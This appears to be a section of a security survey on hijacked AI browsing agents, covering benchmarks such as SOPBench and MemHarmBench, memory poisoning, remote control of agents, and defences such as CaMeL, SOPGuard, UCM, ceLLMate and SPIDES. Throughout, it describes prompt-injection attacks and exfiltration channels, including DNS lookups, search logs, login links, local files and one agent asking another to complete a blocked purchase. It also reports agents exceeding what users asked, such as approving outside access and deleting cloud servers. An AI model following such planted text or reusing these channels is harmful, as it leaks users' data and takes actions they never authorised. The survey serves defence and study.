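Wang and colleagues' benchmark, SOPBench (June 2026), tests a simpler situation in which the user visits two sites. The user asks the agent to work with private information on the first site (the source), then to do something harmless on the second (the sink), such as replying to a comment. The attacker has placed text on the sink that makes the agent write the private information there. The agent doesn't need to open the source again, because the information is still in its history.

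The benchmark has ten categories of source, including banking, email, insurance and pharmacy sites, and five categories of sink: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. This gives 50 combinations. Most of the pages are synthetic, which avoids exposing real data.

The team tested five agentic browsers, using six models in total. VisualWebArena and SeeAct are older research systems, BrowserOS is a newer open-source browser, and Comet and Atlas are commercial products. The team ran each combination 100 times on the open-source systems and three times on the commercial ones. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so the leak rates exclude partial leaks.

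The table shows leaks to X pages, averaged over the ten source categories. The optimised injections came from the automated search described earlier.

| Browser | Model | Hand-written injections | Optimised injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | GPT-5.4 | 95% | 97% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-5.4 | 61% | 86% |
| BrowserOS | GPT-5.4 | 54% | 69% |
| Comet | GPT-5.4 | 21 of 30 runs | Not tested |
| ChatGPT Atlas | GPT-5.5 | 19 of 30 runs | Not tested |

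The first three systems used the same model, so the large gap between SeeAct and BrowserOS must come from something else in their design. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer browsers have stronger safeguards, such as BrowserOS's system prompt, which warns about prompt injection. The systems differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the test how much the warning helped.

Across all five sinks, Comet leaked data in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on the model, and Atlas in 66%. These rates are high for commercial products, especially since the injections were hand-written. On Google Forms, where the attacker owned the page, the two products leaked data in 116 of 120 runs. On the other sites, each combination of product and model leaked data in 53% to 58% of runs.

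Optimising the injections raised leak rates most where the hand-written ones had been least effective. On Reddit pages, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data in 20% of runs with hand-written injections and 54% with optimised ones. In a smaller test with hand-written injections on saved copies of real pages, its leak rates ranged from 40% to 98%, so the high rates don't seem to result only from using synthetic pages.

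In SOPBench, however, the private information is always in the agent's history before the attack begins. An attacker who first had to make the agent open the bank's website would probably succeed less often. Users could reduce this risk by starting a new conversation before visiting another site, but only if the product keeps conversations separate. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet what Alice liked, it listed seven animals, drawing on past conversations and pages from different sites. A malicious page could also plant false information in Comet's memory.

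### How data can leak without an attacker

SOPBench also tested BrowserOS on pages with no hostile text. The sink contained a frame showing a private page from another site. The user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box. The agent included the private information in every run, with all three models.

The agent followed the request correctly, but the user may not have realised that part of the page came from another site, or that the text box would send the summary to the first site's owner. No prompt injection took place, so detecting prompt injection would not help.

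The 100% rate is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice, because the request practically guarantees a leak if the harness passes frames to the model, and many sensitive sites would block attempts to load them in the frame. Wang and colleagues saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites separately and neither contained an injection, which suggests that the injected text caused the leaks in the main test.

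### The Trail of Bits demonstrations

Frames and public replies are only two ways to carry data between sites. Trail of Bits demonstrated several others on commercial products.

In one test, the attacker's text was in a document that the user asked the agent to summarise. The text made the agent open another website where the user was logged in, find the user's name and put it into a web address. Opening that address sent the name out. A similar test used no private page. The agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the personalised results and sent it to the attacker.

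**Leaking through permitted channels.** Some harnesses allow requests only to approved domains, but Trail of Bits got data past this restriction by adding it to the front of an approved domain name. The resulting name didn't exist, but the browser still had to look it up in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, and the lookup contained the data. This works only if the lookup is unencrypted and the attacker can watch the traffic, which rules out most distant attackers.

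A second channel is Google search, which needs no access to the user's network. The agent searches for the stolen data together with very unusual words. Google's Search Console shows website owners which searches their pages appeared in, so an attacker whose page matches the unusual words can read the data there. A harness could block this only by restricting web searches, which many tasks require.

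**Stealing within one site.** In the Instagram attack described earlier, the agent could also send the stolen messages through Instagram's own chat. The data never leaves the site, so confining the agent to one origin would not stop the theft.

**Logging the user in to the attacker's account.** Some websites email users a login link that signs in whoever opens it. In the attack mentioned earlier, the attacker requested one of these links for their own account and put it on a malicious page. The agent opened it when the user asked for a summary.

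**Polluting the browsing history.** Some agentic browsers record the pages an agent visits in the user's history. An attacker can fill that history with illegal or embarrassing sites the user never chose to open. The user could find these entries hard to explain, even though the attack steals nothing.

### Making the agent act on another site

An attacker may want the agent to change something on another site instead of reading from it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated part of this attack on Claude in Chrome, using instructions in a frame to make the agent alter the surrounding page. They had no working prompt injection, so the user had to confirm the change.

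*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested complete attacks on agents built with Browser Use. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. An injected note claimed that an access review was blocking the export, and it linked to a consent page on another site. The agent opened the link and approved an outside application's access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and a note made it register an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

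The unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs without a defence, with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, the agent didn't attempt the action in any of 92 runs. The attacker's access would also outlast the task, so they wouldn't need to hijack the agent again.

The perfect success rate is limited evidence because each scenario used one clear, visible note. In a separate test with a less direct note in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the access in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The test server also never required a password or second confirmation, although some real services would.

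Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access. The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. The same instruction reduced successes to 1 in 10 on an earlier version of the pages, which labelled the hostile note as untrusted. A developer who had tested only the labelled pages would have greatly overestimated the protection the instruction gave.

### How far the comparison with older web attacks goes

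Trail of Bits compares its attacks to two long-standing web security problems. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a trusted site to serve a malicious script, which runs with that site's origin and can read its data. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the user's cookies.

| | Cross-site scripting | Request forgery | Hijacked agent |
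|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplies | A script | A request | Text |
| Where it can act | The site that served the script | Sites that accept the user's cookies | Any site open to the agent |
| Can the attacker read the result? | Yes | Normally not | Yes, if the agent can send it out |
| Usual defence | Make code in users' posts harmless | Require a secret value from the site's own form | Neither of these is enough |

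The Instagram attack is much like a scripting attack, because an ordinary user's post harms whoever views it. But removing code from posts, which stops most scripting attacks, does not stop a plain-text injection. The injected text is also less reliable than a script, which runs the same way each time.

A hijacked agent can both trigger a payment from a bank account the user is logged into and read the bank's page. In ordinary request forgery, the attacker can trigger the payment but normally can't read the page, because the same-origin policy hides the response. Trail of Bits describes its theft from a logged-in site as functionally identical to request forgery, which is true of how the attack uses the session but understates the result.

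The standard defence against request forgery also fails. A bank can put a secret value in its payment form, which other websites can't read, and reject requests that lack the value. But an agent opens the real form, so its request includes the correct value. Hossen considers clickjacking a closer comparison than request forgery, because in both cases the attacker tricks someone or something into pressing a real button on a real page. Websites prevent clickjacking by blocking other sites from displaying their pages in frames, but this doesn't help when the agent opens the page directly.

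Hossen traces the underlying problem to the "confused deputy", a much older idea in computer security. In the original example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler used its own authority on a target the user chose, and nothing checked whether that authority was meant for that target. With a browsing agent, the authority comes from the user's session and the target can come from a stranger's comment. The bank's server can't detect the mismatch because it receives a valid request and has no record of what the user asked the agent to do.

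## How does a compromise last, spread or reach the computer?

Most of the attacks described so far end when the agent finishes its task. The attacker gets one password or one email and has to start again for the next. An attacker gains much more if the hostile text carries over into the next conversation, reaches other accounts and people, or gives access to the user's computer beyond the browser.

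### Text that waits and text that loads every time

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence by how the hostile text gets back into the model's context. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text sits in an email, document or calendar invitation until the agent retrieves it. A comment on the printing company's billing page works this way if the agent visits the page every month. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text is in the agent's own long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's saved memories, and the harness loads it into every conversation.

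The first kind depends on luck, because the user may never ask for anything that brings up the poisoned document. The second kind guarantees that the model reads the text again. Brodt and colleagues call this guaranteed reactivation, but the model may still ignore the text. Deleting the comment removes the first kind, but not an instruction that the agent has copied into its memory.

Some agents store many notes and load only the ones a search finds relevant, so a poisoned note has to turn up in the search. The attack in *InjecMEM* (2026) combines an anchor, which makes the memory system retrieve the note, with a command tuned to work in many contexts. A single interaction was enough to plant both. An analyst therefore needs to know when the harness loads memories as well as where it stores them.

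### What agents do with a poisoned memory

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, University of Washington, 2026) tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which both keep notes about the user and the project in plain text files. The researchers planted one of three instructions in these files and then gave the agent an ordinary task. The instructions were to write code that prints the user's private login key, to install an old software package with known flaws, and to recommend a particular credit card. The table shows how often the agents complied in ten trials each.

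| Model | Wrote code exposing the key | Installed the flawed package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never exposed the key but usually installed the package, probably because the instruction looked like normal project setup. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but this doesn't show resistance, because the model accepted the instruction as legitimate and in one case moved it into the most trusted file in the workspace.

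The team also ran sequences of three sessions, with an unrelated task between two tests of the same instruction. Haiku exposed the key in 60% of first tests and 100% of second tests. The first test had left the hostile code in a program file, and Haiku treated it as an example to follow in the second. Opus refused in both tests, but the instruction was still in memory at the end of all ten sequences. When Opus recognised the credit card rule as an injection, it ignored the rule and asked the user whether to delete it. The rule stayed in memory in nine of ten sequences, so a later session using a weaker model could still have followed it.

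These results apply once someone has poisoned the memory and don't measure how easily an outsider could do that. The team's early attempts to make the agents write hostile outside content into these files did not easily succeed.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence. In one case, an imported note told the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. After checking whether the agent had stored this rule, the team removed the note and asked for a routine summary in a new session. Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw, followed the stored rules in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the agent and model. In 56% of cases on average, the agent followed the rule and completed the task with no visible irregularity, so the user would have had little reason to check.

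Those percentages include only cases where the agent had stored the rule. The first task also asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the team allowed one follow-up if nothing was stored. This makes storage much more likely than if an agent merely came across a hostile page.

In a smaller test that is closer to browsing, Claude Code, using Claude Haiku 5.5, ranked sellers on test web pages. An image on the pages contained a request to remember one seller and rank it first in future. The agent stored the instruction in 52.5% of cases. It chose the attacker's seller in 40% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean. In another test, after four unrelated sessions, the share of agents following a stored rule had fallen only from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

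### How attackers have written to ChatGPT's memory

In October 2025, LayerX reported a way to write to ChatGPT's memory without first getting the model to obey an injected prompt. When a user who is logged in to ChatGPT clicks a link to a malicious page, the page uses request forgery to store hidden instructions in the memory. ChatGPT reads them the next time the user asks for something. Because the memory belongs to the account, the instructions carry over to the user's other browsers and computers.

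LayerX announced this as a way to execute remote code, which is more than it demonstrated. In the demonstration, ChatGPT added a line to a script the user had requested that would fetch code from the attacker's server. The user still had to download and run the script, and ChatGPT displayed a mild warning. LayerX also withheld the technical details, so its own account is the only evidence for the forged request.

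It is well established, however, that web content could get into ChatGPT's memory. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how attackers could put it there through comments on news sites and blogs. This route used prompt injection, so protecting ChatGPT against forged requests would not have blocked the attack.

A browser's history can serve the same purpose. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes an attack in which one click, by the user or the agent, adds invented entries to the history. The agent later reads them as facts about the user. In demonstrations, such entries led Gemini to delete live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account and Atlas to give the attacker access to a private code repository. The entries stay until the user clears the history, and they would not appear in a review of the agent's saved memories.

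### Remote control

An attacker who plants a fixed instruction has to decide in advance what the agent should do. With remote control, the planted instruction makes the agent fetch new orders again and again. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes the first demonstration, against ChatGPT in 2024:

1. The user had ChatGPT open a page on GitHub, where hostile text made it save an instruction in its memory.
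2. At the start of each new conversation, that instruction made ChatGPT open another GitHub page and follow what it found there.
3. The researcher posted new orders on those pages. One changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory, and another made it generate an image.
4. To steal data, the researcher had ChatGPT open addresses on a Microsoft storage service, whose customers can read the logs of requests to their own storage.

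OpenAI had restricted which sites ChatGPT could open when hostile text might be involved, but GitHub and the storage service were both permitted.

Remote control needs persistence because a hijacked agent has no standing connection to the attacker. The harness starts each conversation with a fresh context, so something in that context has to make the model fetch the attacker's next instructions. Without the saved memory, nothing would have made ChatGPT return to the GitHub pages, even if the researcher had kept changing them.

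Brodt and colleagues found only one other case of this kind, Reprompt, in which Microsoft Copilot kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server within a single session. How long the instruction must last depends on the agent, and a session may be long enough if the agent works for hours on one task.

An attacker who hijacks an agent that runs on a schedule doesn't have to wait for the user to start a conversation. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, from March 2026, describes a server that sends orders to hijacked personal assistants. In OpenClaw, the attacker's instruction went into a file that the assistant processes every 30 minutes by default. The researcher then had the assistant open an Outlook inbox and upload a screenshot.

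The control was unreliable. One assistant eventually began to ignore the instruction, another discovered the instruction when summarising its daily notes, and some carried out only part of what they received. These assistants can also run commands on their computers, so the results don't apply directly to an agent that only clicks and types.

### Spreading to other accounts, people and agents

An attacker can spread a compromise to another of the victim's accounts, or the hostile text can reach another victim. *IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 2025) demonstrated spread between accounts in the Comet browser. Text in a GitHub issue, presented as steps for fixing a bug, made Comet open Gmail, read the latest email and post it as a comment on the issue. Comet then marked the issue as resolved. This attack used ordinary browsing in the user's logged-in sessions, while other scenarios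 in the report connected agents to company services through software tools. The report gives no success rate.

A similar attack worked on OpenAI's Operator. According to Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, a GitHub issue led the agent to copy the user's private email address from a Hacker News profile into the attacker's page.

In a later attack described by Zenity, one malicious email and a request to summarise the inbox let an attacker take over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts through Claude in Chrome. The attack used a second copy of Claude to reset the passwords. It worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting.

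ZombieAgent is the better example of spreading between people, but it targeted ChatGPT connected to services such as Gmail, not a browsing agent. ChatGPT used the web only to open URLs that carried data out. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a hostile email that made ChatGPT collect email addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same text to each one. Brodt and colleagues classify this as self-replication, although the attacker's server made the copies. Blocking that server would have stopped both the theft and the spread. A new recipient was at risk only if they had also connected ChatGPT to their email and asked it to do something there.

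ZombieAgent could also persist through a separate attack. When the victim shared a file with ChatGPT, text in the file made ChatGPT save two rules: read a certain email from the attacker before every answer, and remember any sensitive information the user mentions. The first rule would presumably have let the attacker change the instructions by sending a new email.

OpenAI had tried to prevent this combination by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connected service, but Radware found that a chat could still use memory first and then a connected service. OpenAI fixed the flaws on December 16, 2025, before Radware published them in January. Radware reports a 100% success rate for one version of the attack but doesn't give the number of attempts.

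Hostile text can also copy itself without help from the attacker's server. Brodt and colleagues cite Morris II, a 2024 demonstration in which email assistants included the hostile text in the messages they sent, which could then infect other assistants. None of the eight browser and search cases in their review spread this way.

The nearest browser example is Zenity's attack on Atlas, which sent phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account. The messages targeted people, so the attack did not show one browsing agent infecting another. In a related attack, Atlas filled the victim's Amazon cart but couldn't check out, so it asked Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, to place the order. The goods would have gone to the attacker at the victim's expense. Blocking an action for one agent may therefore achieve little if that agent can ask another to perform it.

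### Reading files on the user's computer

Browsers can display local files as well as websites, using addresses that start with `file://`, but normally a person has to choose to open one. Zenity Labs got Comet to open them with the same kind of calendar invitation as in the 1Password attack. This time, a button on the attacker's site led to the computer's folders, and the site presented the search for a password file as a treasure hunt. Comet found the file, read it and sent out the contents in a web address, as it had with the 1Password login. Comet displayed a warning after sending the data in one version of the attack, and no warning in another version that ran in the background.

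Zenity reported the attack on October 22, 2025, and Perplexity responded by adding code that blocks local addresses. According to Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, checks of this type are in the extension that carries out the model's commands. That is a good place for them, because ordinary code doesn't follow instructions in injected text.

Code that blocks local addresses still has to recognise every form they can take. On January 27, 2026, Zenity got past Perplexity's block with a prefix that makes a browser show a page's source. Perplexity issued a second patch on February 11, according to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*. Two days later, Zenity confirmed that the original attack no longer worked. Zenity also describes an undated bypass that added an ending resembling a file type, but doesn't say whether Perplexity has closed it. The domain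 check in Browser Use had a similar weakness. In both products, the check and the browser interpreted the same address differently.

### Local services and command lines

Reading files doesn't let an attacker run programs, so Zenity did that through services already running on the victim's computer. Developers often run tools such as databases and notebooks that they open in a browser at the address "localhost", which refers to the computer itself. These tools may accept commands without a password because outsiders can't normally reach them, but an agent in the user's browser can.

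Comet opened a command line for the attacker through a local AI chat tool, and Gemini in Chrome did so through a Jupyter notebook, a tool for running code. The agent in Edge corrupted a database. Gemini and Edge had restrictions meant to block local pages, but Zenity bypassed them. These attacks show that a browsing agent can give an attacker control of a computer, but only if the victim runs a suitable tool, which many software developers do but most people don't.

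Some agents need no such tool because they already have a command line. Brodt and colleagues list attacks in which a web page made Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, which operates a whole desktop, and Devin, a coding agent, download and run malware. The malware gave the attacker persistence and remote control, so clearing the agent's memory would not have removed the attacker. Browser Use 1.0 may be open to the same kind of attack because its model writes and runs Python code, but this is an inference from its design.

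The security company SquareX published a video in which a malicious extension lets an attack spread from Comet to the whole computer. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* (2025) reports Perplexity's objection that a person in the video performs the steps, including turning on developer mode. SquareX replied that it never claimed Comet installed the extension. The video is therefore weak evidence of what a hijacked agent could do alone.

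### Outdated browsers and container escapes

The remaining two paths are inferred from ordinary browser security. In one, which Trail of Bits warned about, a page exploits an unpatched flaw in Chromium. Chromium runs each site's code in a restricted process, so the attacker would usually need a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. A person who opened the same page would face the same risk, but the agent adds to it by visiting pages the user never chose.

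In Lee and colleagues' attack, a hijacked page sent forged messages to the agent. If that agent can open local files or services, the attacker may not need to break out of the restricted process, and so may not need the second flaw.

For a hosted agent, the last barrier is often a container. Containers usually share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let an attacker out. A careless setting, such as a folder shared with the host, can do the same. The attacker must first run code inside the container, and an agent that can only click and type doesn't allow that. Mudryi and colleagues listed container escape as a threat but did not demonstrate it. An attacker may not need to escape, because isolated agents still send messages to other agents. *Agent Commander* gives the example of an agent that summarises a hostile email and passes the summary to a main agent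 with more access.

### What would remain in the logs

Zenity Labs warns that many actions in the attack on Comet's local files would look legitimate in logs, because the agent acts as the user. An investigator would need to connect each action to the text the model had just read. *Agent Commander* therefore recommends logging prompts and monitoring configuration files for changes.

Where the agent runs also affects who can detect a compromise. ZombieAgent ran entirely on OpenAI's servers, so it left no trace on the victim's computer or in the company's network traffic, according to KBI Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover*. Only OpenAI and the connected services could have had useful records. The vendor may also be able to detect an attack while it is being prepared. Zenity's researchers refined their calendar text through many attempts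 between two of their own accounts, a process they describe as noisy and as giving defenders a chance to spot attackers.

The table uses the same layer numbers as before. Most of the last column is inferred from how the attacks work.

| Path | Layers | Evidence for browsing agents | What logs might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text waiting in a document or history | 1, 2 | Demonstrated | The text itself, and each time the harness loaded it |
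| Text saved in memory | 1, 2 | Demonstrated on ChatGPT while it read web pages | The memory entry, and perhaps the page open when the agent saved it |
| Remote control | 1, 2, 3 | Demonstrated on ChatGPT's browsing tool in 2024 | Regular visits to the same site that no task explains |
| Spread to the user's other accounts | 1, 3, 6 | Demonstrated on Comet, Operator and Claude in Chrome | Normal-looking actions in each service, close together in time |
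| Spread to other people or agents | 1, 3, 7 | Phishing messages and use of another agent demonstrated on Atlas; self-copying text only on other kinds of agent | Similar messages to many contacts, or requests to another assistant |
| Local files | 1, 3, 4, 6 | Demonstrated on Comet | Local addresses, then a long address on an unfamiliar site |
| Local services | 1, 3, 4, 6 | Demonstrated on Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Edge | Requests in the local tool's own log, and new programs started by it |
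| The agent's own command line | 1, 3, 4 | Demonstrated on desktop and coding agents that read web pages | Commands, downloaded programs and new outgoing connections |
| Outdated browser | 1, 3, 4 | Inferred | A visit to an unfamiliar page, perhaps followed by a crash |
| Container escape | 4 | Inferred | Unexpected programs or file access on the host |

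## What limits the damage after the agent is hijacked?

Once hostile text controls the model, a defence can't depend on the model behaving correctly. Developers can add measures that reset, watch or restrict an existing agent, or they can redesign the agent so that a hijacked model can't complete a theft.

### Resetting, watching and restricting the agent

Mudryi and colleagues recommend several operational measures drawn from other researchers' work. They report no tests of their own, so most of the useful evidence comes from attacks published since.

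In a **session reset**, the harness ends the conversation and clears the context, either when it detects a possible attack or routinely between tasks. This should prevent leaks like those in SOPBench, where the private data was still in the agent's history when it reached the hostile page. The reset has to cover long-term memory too, or the harness will load any malicious instruction stored there into the next session. It can't take back a password that the agent has already sent.

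**Memory inspection.** One method scans the agent's memory for text that a language model scores as unusually predictable, since such text might be a known attack. This seems weak against a plainly worded rule, such as one that changes the recipient of expense summaries. Another method uses a second model to look for planted instructions, which helps only if something then deletes them. In the *Bad Memory* tests, a rule that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised as hostile usually stayed in memory.

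**Logging and throttling.** The harness records the agent's actions and pauses the agent after a suspicious sequence, such as downloading a file, running code and sending data out. Rate limits could slow an agent that sends phishing messages to all of a victim's contacts. They do little against the theft of one password, which may take only one request.

After a possible compromise, a safe mode limits the agent to reading, and anything riskier fails or waits for a person. Mudryi and colleagues point to OpenAI's Operator, where a separate monitor model could pause a task. A safe mode has to count opening a web address as risky, because an agent that only reads pages may still leak data through the addresses it opens. Comet, for example, sent out the 1Password login inside an address.

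Except for routine resets and fixed rate limits, these measures work only if the attack is detected. This is a serious weakness when the agent completes the user's task as well as the attacker's.

### Separate profiles and user approval

A separate browser profile limits the damage even if the attack goes undetected. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in their own browser instance, without access to the user's cookies, history or stored data. A hijacked agent then can't use the user's logged-in sessions at a bank or password vault.

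A separate profile is less convenient, since the agent can no longer use accounts where the user is already logged in. The user can log in again inside the separate profile, but this exposes that account. For the invoice task, the firm's owner could keep a profile logged in to only the printing company and the bank. A hostile comment might still cause the agent to redirect the payment, but the agent couldn't reach the firm's email.

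User approval can stop a payment to the wrong account if the request shows the account number and the user checks it. Trail of Bits thinks reviews can work for short content, but it doubts that people will read long previews carefully and warns of "security theater". Approval also has to cover the harmful steps. One of Zenity's attacks on Claude in Chrome succeeded even though the agent was set to ask before acting.

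### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

A stronger approach is planner-executor separation, in which the planner never receives untrusted text. In one version, the dual-LLM pattern, a second model reads that text but has no tools.

In the invoice task, the planner would receive only the owner's request. It might plan to find the amount due, call it A, and pay A to the printer. The reader would then find the amount on the billing page, and the harness would insert it into the payment without passing it to the planner. A hostile comment could still make the reader return a false amount.

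CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, addresses part of this problem by tagging each value with its source and permitted readers. Ordinary code checks these tags before every tool call and blocks any call that would break their restrictions, which is a form of information-flow control. If a hijacked agent tries to email a confidential document to an outsider, CaMeL blocks the email because the outsider isn't a permitted reader.

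Mudryi and colleagues cite a similar system, f-secure, that reduced successful injections to 0% in its benchmarks. The separation is harder to achieve in a browser. An email tool's functions can be specified before the planner runs, but a browsing agent normally has to look at a page to find the right button, and strangers may have written some of that page.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes the whole plan, including loops and branches, before any model sees the screen. A quarantined vision model then reports what is on the screen when the plan requires it, and a verifier stops the run if a report shows signs of an attack. The attacker can't add steps, but may be able to choose between existing ones. If the plan includes paying a late fee when the bill is overdue, a fake overdue notice could trigger that payment. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*,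 call this branch steering and note that the system remains vulnerable to it. The plan also has to cover every page the agent might meet, which makes the agent less flexible.

### Rules based on origins

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The harness would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, counting each file as a separate origin:

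- With no origins on the list, the agent may make requests freely.
- With one origin, it may make requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it may make no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

Web search would be available only while the list is empty, since search results mix many sources and the search itself can leak data.

This rule would stop a hostile comment on the printer's page from making the agent send the owner's bank balance to an attacker. It would also stop the agent from paying the invoice, because the agent couldn't open the bank's website after reading it. The rule doesn't prevent theft within one site, such as the attack through Instagram messages. Trail of Bits proposes the rule but reports no test of it.

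SOPGuard, from Wang and colleagues, is more permissive:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text together with the page's origin.
2. When the model produces something new, such as an average of several figures, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used. The new text inherits their origins.
3. Before the agent writes into a page, SOPGuard compares the origins of the text with the origin of the page.
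4. If any of them differ, it stops and asks the user.

SOPGuard cut the violation rate on SOPBench to zero in the open-source browser BrowserOS. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before and took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. However, Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it. The result therefore shows that SOPGuard interrupted the unwanted transfers, but not whether real users would refuse them.

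The second step looks like the weak point, because the model labels the origins of its own output and may have just read hostile text. SOPGuard could avoid this by attaching every origin in the history to everything the model writes, but that would cause many false alarms. In tests with up to ten origins, the labels from GPT-5.4 and o3 had an average overlap of at least 0.955 out of 1 with those of human annotators. Attacks aimed at the labelling raised the violation rate only slightly, though Wang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist.

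SOPGuard also ignores transfers within one site and harmful actions that move no data, such as deleting a code repository.

### Hiding untrusted text

Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), the design in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, replaces untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders. The agent still sees the layout, the buttons and the site's own text. If it needs information from the masked content, it queries a quarantined model, whose answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. For example, if the query is whether a comment disputes the invoice, the agent receives only "yes" or "no", whatever else the comment contains.

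Nikolić and colleagues tested UCM on a simulated GitLab site with stronger versions of the WASP attacks. The attacks succeeded in 17% of runs with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt, and none with UCM. When the researchers wrongly labelled one element as trusted, the success rate with UCM rose to 6%. On ten purpose-built websites, the agent completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it, but cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much to run. Four of the 41 types of GitLab task needed names, email addresses or other free text, which UCM releases only with the user's approval.

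An attacker can still make the quarantined model give a wrong answer in the right format. Suppose the user wants to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't see the project names, so it asks the quarantined model about each project in turn. If an attacker's project fools it into answering yes, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. UCM also doesn't track private data, so it has no rule about where that data may go.

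### Checking the requests that reach the server

ceLLMate leaves the agent's view of the page alone and checks the HTTP requests its browser sends. Meng and colleagues chose this level because a click has no fixed meaning. A click at one position may open an email or delete it. They also found that forbidding an agent to navigate directly to Hacker News didn't keep it away, because it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. A request to add a login key to an account, by contrast, looks the same however the agent reached the button.

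Each website publishes an "agent sitemap" that translates requests into named actions, such as placing an order. The site's developers or another trusted party then write rules for those actions, such as a maximum price. Before the agent starts, a language model picks the rules that fit the user's task, and the user confirms them. The model has seen no web pages at that point, so a page can't influence its choice. The best models chose rules with more than 94% accuracy.

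ceLLMate can also count requests. Without a count, an agent limited to orders under $50 could place two orders for $49. In tests it blocked the WASP attacks and added 7.25% to 15% to the waiting time.

Requests that the rules allow go through even if hostile text influenced them, because the system does not track that influence. A rule permitting one payment of up to $500 would stop a second payment, but not a first one to the attacker's account. Blocking the first payment would require a rule about the recipient. If a sitemap omits an action, the agent is no safer than before.

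| Design | What it blocks | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits origin rule | All requests once the agent has read two origins | Theft within one site | Users who accept that most tasks across sites will fail |
| SOPGuard | Unapproved transfers of text to another origin | Leaks within one site, harmful actions that move no data | A model that can trace its own sources |
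| UCM | Instructions in text labelled untrusted | False data, leaks of private data | Correct labels and an honest site owner |
| ceLLMate | Requests outside the approved rules | Harmful use of a permitted request | A sitemap and rules for each site |

### How SPIDES works

SPIDES, published by Zverev and colleagues in October 2026, gives each page element two labels to track where its data came from and who may receive it. The integrity label is Trusted if the site's operator vouches for the content and Untrusted if not. The reader label lists who may receive the content, either everyone (Public) or the user and certain origins.

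The user keeps a list of trusted sites, and the operators of those sites write the labels into their page code. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as Untrusted and Public.

The harness also keeps a label for the model's whole context, which starts as Trusted and Public. Let I and R be the integrity and readers of an element, and let I_ctx and R_ctx be those of the context. SPIDES hides the element if

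(I_ctx = Trusted and I = Untrusted) or R_ctx ⊄ R.

The system hides an element if showing it would make the context less trusted or allow fewer parties to receive the context's contents. The agent sees a variable name in place of the text. It can pass the variable to a quarantined model, whose answer becomes another hidden variable, or it can inspect the variable, which reveals the text and tightens the context's label. The label never loosens during the task.

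Before an action, the harness applies one or both of these tests:

- **Trusted action:** neither the context nor the action's input contains untrusted information.
- **Permitted flow:** the destination is an authorised reader of everything in the context and the input.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reading a page or switching tabs | Always allowed |
| Filling in a field without submitting it, on any site | Must pass either test |
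| Clicking, navigating or submitting on an untrusted site | Must pass either test |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on a trusted site | Must pass the trusted-action test |
| Running code | Always blocked |

If an action fails, SPIDES prompts the user. The rules are stricter on trusted sites because the user has accounts there, so a click could spend money.

### One shop page, step by step

Zverev and colleagues illustrate the labels with a shop page that contains a listing for £79 earbuds, a customer review and the user's saved card. The shop labels the product text Trusted and the review Untrusted. Only the user and the shop may read the card details. The review contains an instruction for the agent to email an outside address.

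At first, the agent sees the product and the price, but only variable names in place of the review and the card. If the user has asked it to buy the earbuds, it can click the purchase button. The context is still Trusted, and the hostile review has had no effect.

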